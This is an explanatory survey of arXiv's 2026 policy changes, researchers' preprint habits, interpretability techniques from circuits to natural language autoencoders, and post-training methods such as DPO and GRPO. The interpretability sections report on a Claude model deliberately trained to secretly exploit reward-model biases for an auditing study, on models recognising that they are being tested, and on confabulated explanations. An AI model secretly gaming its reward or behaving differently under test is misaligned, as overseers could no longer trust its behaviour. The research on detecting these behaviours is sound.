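Since 21 January, anyone submitting to an arXiv field for the first time has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field, according to a news report that Library Learning Space (2026) reproduced. Previously, an email address at a university or another reputable institution was enough. Ralph Wijers, a University of Amsterdam astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to hold back fraudulent submissions.

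arXiv's endorsement rule affects outsiders who want to respond to a paper. A neuroscientist who has posted in biology for years would need a computer scientist's endorsement to post a critique of an AI paper under computer science. People with no institution may find it harder still to get one. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argues that the requirement affects some groups more than others and proposes a provisional route with a review by arXiv itself. The researcher had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and says arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. This is one side's account, though the researcher published the correspondence with it.

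The second change is that, since 11 February, authors have had to submit in English or supply a full English translation. Physics Today (2026) reported that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, which arXiv's administrators called a record. Wijers said it "was not a 100% comfortable decision", and the availability of free translation software settled the matter. arXiv accepts machine translations if they are faithful to the original, according to Slator, a translation-industry news site. The rule lets a newcomer who reads only English read some papers she otherwise couldn't, but some of what she reads will be machine-translated, and a translation error may look like an error in the research.

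The third change is the one-year suspension that arXiv introduced in May for authors who post unchecked output from a language model. heise online, a German technology news site, reported that after the suspension, arXiv will take these authors' papers only if a reputable journal or conference has already accepted them. According to a summary by the aggregator Particle News, a moderator documents the problem, a section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal. The evidence has to be plain, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's instructions left in the text.

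The Next Web pointed out that the rule won't stop researchers from using language models to write fluent papers with false claims or invented data. The new rules should reduce the number of obviously worthless papers, but they give a newcomer no more reason to believe the plausible ones.

### What researchers say about preprints

*Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest look at how researchers handle this. The team interviewed 15 people for about an hour each. Eight worked in AI, four in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and three in both. Seven were PhD students and five were professors, and participants' research experience ranged from two years to more than thirty. The interviewers asked participants what proportion of their papers they posted as preprints, at what stage and why, how they rated the quality of preprints, and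 how the growth of the field had affected them. They recruited most participants by emailing them directly.

Zhou and colleagues interviewed fifteen people, too few to show how common an opinion is. Thirteen cited visibility, but the other two may not have brought it up, because the interviews followed each person's answers instead of a fixed questionnaire. Everyone in the sample belonged to the field, so the study doesn't include outsiders trying to enter it.

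Five participants posted all their papers and two had never posted any. Nine described posting as a community norm, and one had picked it up from her adviser without discussing it. Many linked posting to competition. A PhD student compared arXiv to insurance, because if a paper comes out late, other authors will cite someone else's instead and those citations are lost for good. Another had seen two very similar papers appear on arXiv two days apart, and thought either team would have lost its claim to the idea if it had waited. Job applicants wanted something to show employers while their papers were still under review.

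Authors now post earlier, too. ACL, the leading conference on language processing, used to bar authors from posting or publicising a paper in the two months before submission, so that reviewers wouldn't know whose work it was, but it has dropped the rule. As a result, arXiv readers now see more papers before any reviewer has commented on them.

Complaints about peer review were the other main reason. Eleven participants found reviews poor or too strict, and seven said reviews took too long. One associate professor described a paper that spent two years in review and was rejected after a minor revision. She also said that authors sometimes make changes they disagree with to satisfy reviewers, and then prefer the arXiv version. This makes it harder for a newcomer to choose between the two versions, because the published one has had more scrutiny but the authors may agree more with the draft.

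The participants disagreed about how to judge unreviewed papers. Three thought conference and journal papers were better because reviewers had checked them. Eight said that neither reviewed nor unreviewed papers were better by default. Two thought that peer review made little difference, and one of these had stopped browsing conference proceedings and now looked for papers relevant to his work wherever they appeared. Ten worried about the lack of quality control. The most experienced participant, a professor with more than thirty years in research, said there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv", including papers that conferences had kept rejecting. A PhD student advised checking the quality yourself.

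That advice suits people who already know the field. A specialist can often tell from the baselines and the choice of benchmark whether a paper is serious. The neuroscientist and the statistician may not notice that a baseline is a method other researchers abandoned a year ago. The participants who preferred to ignore publication status were relying on knowledge that a newcomer doesn't have.

Even researchers found it hard to keep up. A PhD student in human-computer interaction said she missed the early part of her doctorate, when people chased trends less. Another, in AI, said he had to work to resist the fear of missing out that social media caused, and that researchers could once spend a year on a problem but now had to do it fast or drop it. A third student recommended posting a paper before a conference, because afterwards readers are tired and the work already feels a little out of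 date. A newcomer who starts with the proceedings may therefore be learning what the field was discussing some months earlier, which may suit her if she needs results that others have had time to examine.

An assistant professor pointed out that preprints help lawmakers and others outside universities, who often have no journal subscriptions and may be able to read only the free copy. Tran and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why commenters on AI rules cite so many preprints. But the professor who complained about garbage had noticed that Google Scholar favours the arXiv version of a paper, which makes the published version harder to find. She would have liked readers to see that her work had passed review.

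## Interpretability techniques from 2021 to 2026

Interpretability specialists can lose confidence in a technique before any conference publishes the paper that tests it, so a newcomer who waits for peer-reviewed papers may learn of the problem late. The table below dates the main techniques since 2021. Its third column gives the first finding that undercut a technique's main promise. Choosing that finding involved some judgement, and smaller criticisms often came earlier.

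| Technique | First appearance | First strong negative result | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis of small transformers | December 2021, Transformer Circuits Thread | September 2022: toy models showed how one neuron can mix unrelated concepts | Shared vocabulary; seldom the method for large models |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models | 2023, on the Thread and in an independent preprint | Early 2025: simpler methods did as well or better in two large tests | Widely used, value disputed |
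| Transcoders | 2024, NeurIPS paper | August 2025: a toy model in which transcoders misrepresent the computation | Building blocks of attribution graphs |
| Crosscoders | October 2024, "preliminary note" on the Thread | Nothing as broad as the SAE tests | Specialist tool for comparing layers or models |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025, on the Thread | August 2025: the same toy model, since the graphs rely on transcoders | Used to examine single prompts |
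| Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | May 2026, on the Thread, and independently by Chalnev | By October 2026: nearly equal scores from almost entirely false explanations | Newest; several repairs on offer |

### Circuits in small transformers

Anthropic's interpretability team began with transformers of one or two layers, which are small enough to work out by hand. They treated each model as a sum of paths from input token to predicted token, and multiplied the weight matrices along each path to get a table of how much each input token raises or lowers the chance of each possible next token. In a one-layer model, a path through an attention head amounts to a rule such as "if *keep* came earlier and the current word is *in*, make *mind* more likely". With two layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first, and induction heads appear. In March 2022, Anthropic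 proposed that induction heads are the main way models pick up patterns from the text they are given.

The approach was hard to extend to large models because their neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" (September 2022) offered an explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, a network with two neurons can fit two features in perpendicular directions, or three in directions 120 degrees apart. With three, a feature of strength 1 also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two directions. This interference does little harm if the features are rarely active together, but anyone who reads the neurons one at a time sees a mixture of features.

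### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation (the list of numbers inside the model at one point in the text) into feature values, and its decoder turns those values back into an activation.

Suppose the activation has two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the SAE has three features, A, B and C. The encoder has a pair of weights for each: (0.5, −1) for A, (−1, 0.5) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C. For each feature, it multiplies each weight by the matching activation number and adds the two products, which gives −2.5 for A, −1 for B and 5 for C. It then replaces negative values with zero, so the feature values are z = (0, 0, 5).

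In the decoder, A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.8). Five times C's direction is (3, 4), so the reconstruction x̂ equals the original.

Training minimises a loss with two parts, the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the total size of the feature values:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

With λ = 0.1, the solution above has an error of 0 and a penalty of 0.5. Setting A to 3 and B to 4 would also reconstruct x perfectly, but the penalty would be 0.7, so training favours the description with one active feature. The penalty also makes the SAE learn feature values that are too small. If C is 4.95 instead of 5, the error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.495, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4975. Newer designs such as TopK drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values.

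Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32 features for every number in the activation, or 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They allowed 80 to 320 features to be active at a time. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the texts that activate it most, or have a language model read them and write a label.

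Sparse autoencoders are older than language models, and researchers had used them on images by 2011. In October 2023, Anthropic applied one to a one-layer transformer and reported many interpretable features. Early features from small language models had clear meanings, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". In May 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and reported that some of the features appeared relevant to safety. The best-known feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into its answers.

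Researchers don't know which concepts a language model uses, so they judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how well they reconstructed activations and how readable their features looked.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model without showing how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same parts but is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, so its features represent a step of the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda presented transcoders at NeurIPS in 2024.

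Crosscoders use one set of features for several layers at once. Each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer, so a concept that persists through ten layers counts as one feature instead of appearing once in each of ten separate SAEs. Crosscoders can also compare two models. If researchers train one on a model and its fine-tuned version, a feature whose decoder direction is close to zero in the original may represent something that fine-tuning added. Anthropic introduced crosscoders for both purposes in October 2024 and published a follow-up on comparing models in February 2025. It described both texts as preliminary notes.

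Attribution graphs, which Anthropic published in March 2025, apply transcoders to one prompt at a time. The researchers first replace the parts of the model that process each token separately with transcoder features, then run the prompt and record which features are active. Holding the attention patterns fixed, they calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one by multiplying the feature's value by the weight of the connection. For example, a feature with a value of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1. They then delete the weak connections and follow the remaining ones from the prompt to the answer.

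During safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) includes an attribution graph for this answer. The graph shows that features for "ends in 91" were active before the calculator ran and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature at the calculator's result. The model had worked out the sum itself and relied on its own answer.

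An attribution graph's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the transcoders used to build it. A transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly while computing it differently from the layer, and the graph would then show a mechanism the model doesn't have. Anthropic published a toy model of this failure in August 2025. The original graphs also left attention patterns unexplained, which Kamath and colleagues began to fix in July 2025. By then Anthropic had also proposed replacing the standard transcoder with a sparse mixture of linear transforms. Outside groups have since re-run attribution graphs on open-weight models.

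### The 2025 tests of SAEs

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* using probing, which means training a simple classifier, or probe, on a model's activations to detect a property of the text. They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page.

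For each text, the study took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples. The study compared them with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random yes example above a random no example.

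With this many methods, SAE probes could perform best on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose methods as a practitioner would, picking the best one for each dataset on validation data and scoring it on separate test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse.

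The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do better under difficult conditions, because a small set of meaningful features might keep a probe from learning chance patterns in the data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the labels. They also tested probes on altered data, for example with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes did not improve average results under any of these conditions, and on the altered data they often did worse than logistic regression. The team repeated its core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

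These results were more negative than those in the team's first post, as the researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanied the paper. They said that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline, and added, "We really wanted SAEs to win!" Someone who had read only the first post would have thought better of the method than the researchers did a few months later.

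The other large test was AxBench, by Wu and colleagues (2025). *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts, and had various methods detect the concept using Gemma-2-2B. Four baselines beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present. AxBench also tested steering, which means making the model include a concept in its answer. Another language model scored the answers for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning beat steering with SAE features.

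Peng and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. Its features hold less information about the text than the original activation, so a classifier trained directly on the activation has more to work with. SAE probes could do better only if the discarded information was mostly misleading.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported similar results in a blog post that they didn't consider a good fit for a paper. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt missing from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority "for the moment".

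Two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also co-wrote the 113-dataset study, so the two results are not fully independent. AxBench came from a separate group. The 113-dataset study was on arXiv in February, and its version of record appeared in the ICML proceedings in July. The DeepMind team, one of the best known in the field, had changed its plans four months before that.

The comments under the post are as useful as the post. Sam Marks objected that probing doesn't test whether SAEs represent concepts cleanly or completely. He thought even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe. He also argued that when a simple method from outside interpretability wins, the result should lower expectations of interpretability in general, and that researchers had chosen practical tasks badly.

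One of the post's authors replied that the probing results were only part of the reason. Several other applications had failed, including attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and researchers had found flaws in the SAEs themselves, such as missing features. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, or involved discovery. The author acknowledged that the team disagreed about how much weight the probing results deserved. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

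By early December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had turned the decision into a general programme, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The programme moves away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and have results it can check. It advises researchers to begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only after those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited the example of Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

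Anthropic kept working on SAEs. Its researchers published a note in May 2026 on predicting which features will steer a model's behaviour, and the note on turn-averaged SAEs in June. A newcomer who read only DeepMind's posts would think the method had been abandoned, but would hardly notice the dispute from reading the Thread alone.

### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

In 2026, researchers examined the measures that SAE developers had used to claim progress. Korznikov and colleagues began by making artificial activations from known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

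When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic setting, with some features far more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well even when it learns the wrong features.

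They also used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where the true features are unknown, to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions or encoder weights stayed fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" version could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

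The abstract's claim that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, so each feature can still learn a lot. The versions with fully random parts did worse on several measures. The ordinary JumpReLU SAE (a type that sets a threshold for each feature) explained 85% of the variance and the soft-frozen version 79%, but fixing the decoder or the encoder at random cut this to 58% and 60%. On a test of editing facts inside the model, a fully trained SAE of another type scored 0.72–0.74 and the versions with fixed parts 0.57–0.63. Still, the fully random versions did far better than they would if these measures detected only real features. In one comparison of how well a single feature identifies a concept,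 an SAE with a fixed random decoder tied with the trained SAE at 0.70.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps show whether score gaps of a few hundredths are meaningful. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, and scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. He used the spread to calculate the smallest difference between two single runs that noise alone is unlikely to explain. The table applies his thresholds to the headline scores of Korznikov and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because he tested a different SAE, though it read the same layer of the same model.

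| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Gap | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The trained SAE probably has a real but small lead on interpretability, while the difference on concept detection is within the noise. The soft-frozen version leads on editing by more than the test's noise, but this may reflect a lucky training run. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", which is a fair reading of the numbers.

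Two of the six benchmarks Chanin audited, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, gave lower scores as training went on at some settings, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. He also trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Developers of SAE designs often justify a change by a small gain on such tests, so some of the improvements published since 2024 may be noise. A newcomer can safely put off learning the differences between most SAE variants.

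The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of probing based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Natural language autoencoders

Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the 113-dataset study, moved to Anthropic and co-led the work on its next technique, the natural language autoencoder. This also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text.

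The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. It learns by ordinary regression to minimize the squared distance between its output and the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction.

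When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text and trained both copies on the summaries. After this warm start, the copies explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

The explanations led to some discoveries that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The team investigated and found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The team also edited an explanation, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and turned the edit into a change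 in the model's activity. The model then produced the new rhyme about half the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account, reported that explanations showed signs of Claude recognising a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The team counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled explanations mentioned a test, a rule it chose arbitrarily. The paper warns against reading such figures as the model's degree of belief.

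The known weakness of natural language autoencoders is confabulation, since nothing in the loss requires an explanation to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many specific claims about the text were false, though usually related to its theme. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and checking them by other methods. A later outside test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, found that 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were accurate in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 results.

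The outside testers trained their own versions on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code. They used normal summaries for the warm start in one run, and in another they told Claude to make every statement in the summaries false.

| Warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
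| False summaries | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, although almost all of one version's statements were false. The testers suspect that a few accurate details account for most of the reconstruction, since the false explanations still quoted the correct final word. In another run, they kept only the paragraph about the last token, and that version explained 67%. Their model was small and they trained on a fifth of the documents Anthropic used, so their rate of false claims doesn't apply to Claude, but the loose connection between reconstruction and truth probably does. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less well (61%) than theirs, but its claims were far more accurate.

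Other researchers reached the same conclusion in different ways. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly, much as a barcode identifies a product without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) highlights an early result by Slava Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. His explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the 95.7% as a sign that the reconstruction loop worked, which is little evidence that the descriptions were good.

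Within months, three papers proposed repairs. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, which curbed the growth of false claims on three families of open models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first recovers the source text from the activation and then has a separate model answer questions about it, so that a reader can inspect the intermediate step. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the verbalizer use several layers and positions. They also found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but long training made some of the auditing results worse. Dan Mossing also worked on the original paper.

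### SAEs as tools of discovery

Peng and colleagues offer the most developed defence of SAEs. They observe that in the failed tests, researchers already had a concept and wanted to detect it or steer towards it. SAEs have done better when researchers are looking for unknown concepts, as in "What do headlines that attract clicks have in common?" An SAE can list thousands of candidate concepts without supervision, while a probe needs someone to name the concept first. Movva and colleagues, including several of the same authors, used SAEs this way on headlines and congressional speeches.

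The defence holds up well for data like these. If researchers use an SAE to form the hypothesis that, for example, headlines about protest get more clicks, they can test it on new headlines whether or not the model actually uses that feature. Even a partly random SAE could lead to a good hypothesis. It is still unclear whether other methods could produce equally good hypotheses with fewer resources, as one commenter on the DeepMind post suspected.

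The evidence is weaker when the aim is to discover something about a model or a training set. Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAEs on such tasks, including finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

The auditing game in the NLA paper is a more direct test. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to secretly exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. An automated auditor then had to find this hidden aim. With NLAs but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Without NLAs it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any set-up. They revealed features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim that connected them.

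This counts against SAEs for auditing, with two reservations. First, the team trained the SAE on general text. In an earlier version of the game, SAEs had helped when researchers trained them on the same data as the model, although they may then have worked mostly as a search engine for incriminating documents. Second, the comparison comes from the developers of the rival method, NLAs. Even with NLAs, the auditor succeeded in at most 15% of attempts.

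### What lasted

The ideas behind these techniques have lasted better than the techniques themselves. Superposition, polysemanticity, features as directions and induction heads had all been published by 2022, and papers from 2026 still use them with little explanation. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, based their artificial data on the superposition hypothesis. The early Thread articles are still a sound place for a neuroscientist to learn these terms.

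Simple tools have lasted too. Linear probes are older than the whole series and remain the baseline that newer methods have to beat. SAEs now have a smaller role, often as a check on other methods. The NLA paper used SAE features to test its explanations, and attribution graphs to confirm what the explanations suggested about the rigged calculator. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring models' internals, now hosts NLAs and the Jacobian lens alongside SAEs. It also recently added millions of ordinary neurons, whose muddled meanings had made SAEs seem necessary.

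The training recipes went out of date fastest. TopK and similar designs replaced the penalty on activation size used in the 2023 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the benchmarks that ranked these newer designs proved unreliable. Researchers also expect less than they did. They once hoped for a complete inventory of a model's concepts, and now expect hints that they then have to confirm.

As in 2023, the central problem is that researchers have no independent record of what a model represents. Many of the questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concern this problem. Without such a record, researchers train explanations to reconstruct activations and hope that the explanations are true. SAE researchers took more than a year to show on a large scale how weak that assumption is. Anthropic's team stated the same weakness on the day it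 published NLAs, and outsiders were measuring it within months.

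## Post-training techniques from 2022 to 2026

Post-training researchers, unlike interpretability researchers, can test a model before and after training and count the correct answers. They have changed their main method twice since 2022 because of such scores, mostly through model reports and preprints. The scores deserve less trust than they seem to, because in 2025 one team raised a model's maths result by more than 20 points by rewarding its answers at random.

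### Human feedback and PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard method in 2022, when OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into an assistant. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Researchers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores any answer. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

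That algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017. Some prompts are easier than others, so PPO needs to know whether a score is good for its prompt. Another network, the critic, predicts the score, and the actual score minus the prediction is the answer's advantage, A. For each token, PPO also calculates r, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. It then maximises

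min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer that started with a probability of 0.10 earns nothing more once it passes 0.12. One lucky answer therefore can't change the model much. RLHF also penalises the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, because a model that drifts too far may find text that the reward model overrates. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

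The procedure keeps four networks in memory: the model, its frozen copy, the reward model and the critic. Later methods each removed some of these networks.

### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that researchers could skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, writes the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) as

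L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer people preferred, and y₂ is the one they rejected. The probability the model gives an answer is π, and the probability its frozen copy gives that answer is π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count.

Before training, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.386, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. But the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. It would also be 0.626 if the preferred answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The lost probability would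 then have gone to text that nobody had compared. PPO is less prone to this because it keeps scoring what the model currently writes.

Researchers noticed such weaknesses early. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in a paper whose title asked whether DPO is superior. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this the most notable analysis of its kind and credits it with showing DPO's drawbacks experimentally.

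Other researchers tried to fix problems with DPO. IPO replaces the logarithm with a squared loss that aims at a fixed gap. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, without pairs. SimPO drops the frozen copy and divides each answer's log-probability by its length, and ORPO combines preference learning with ordinary fine-tuning in one stage. Some of these methods may differ less than they appear to. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025), which reduces such formulas to a standard form, gives SimPO and ORPO the same code, though it lists KTO as irreducible.

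Comparisons of these variants have mostly favoured DPO itself or found no consistent winner. *PORT* (2024) tuned four methods separately and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. DPO answered 58.9% correctly, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO scored almost the same at their best settings, but DPO's score dropped sharply at slightly worse ones. A variant may therefore suit someone who can't do much tuning. The ranking also depends on the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found ORPO ahead on average when training started from two models trained only to predict text, and no clear leader when it started from models already trained as assistants.

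Li ran the largest of these comparisons, using one model family (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5) and the same data and settings for every method. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, and no variant beat it by a statistically significant margin. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

Li's conclusion that changes to the loss bring negligible gains is a little stronger than his data allow. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO (p = 0.013), but the difference was not significant because Li properly divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the 19 comparisons. Five runs per method are too few to rule out a gain of that size. Li also used the same settings for all the methods, which puts any that needs its own tuning at a disadvantage.

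In Li's study, much of the difference between methods on this test came from whether the model wrote its answer in the expected form. At 3 billion parameters, the untrained model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when the marking software accepted other answer formats. SimPO ranked last on the smaller models but first at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the five methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of each other.

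### GRPO and answers a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answers, so training doesn't need people to say which answer they prefer. The program can compare the final number in a maths solution with the known result, or run code against tests. Training on the results of these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

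The usual algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in a preprint about a maths model in February 2024. It spread after January 2025, when DeepSeek reported using it to train R1, a reasoning model whose paper later went through journal review. GRPO keeps PPO's clip but drops the critic. The model answers each prompt several times, and the group's average reward takes the place of the critic's prediction:

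A = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Each correct answer's reward is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer's is 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. GRPO then makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the other six less likely.

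Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, base their argument on this standard deviation. With k correct answers out of G, it equals √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, which is largest when half the answers are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, March 2025) proposed leaving out the division. In the example, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25. A correct answer still counts three times as much as a wrong one, so the relative weights within the group stay the same. The division matters when one training step covers many prompts, because it changes how much each prompt counts. The table shows this effect for eight answers, where "Total push" is the sum of the positive advantages.

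| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Advantages with division (correct / wrong) | Advantages without it | Total push with division | Total push without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.331 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.433 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 3.46 | 1.50 |
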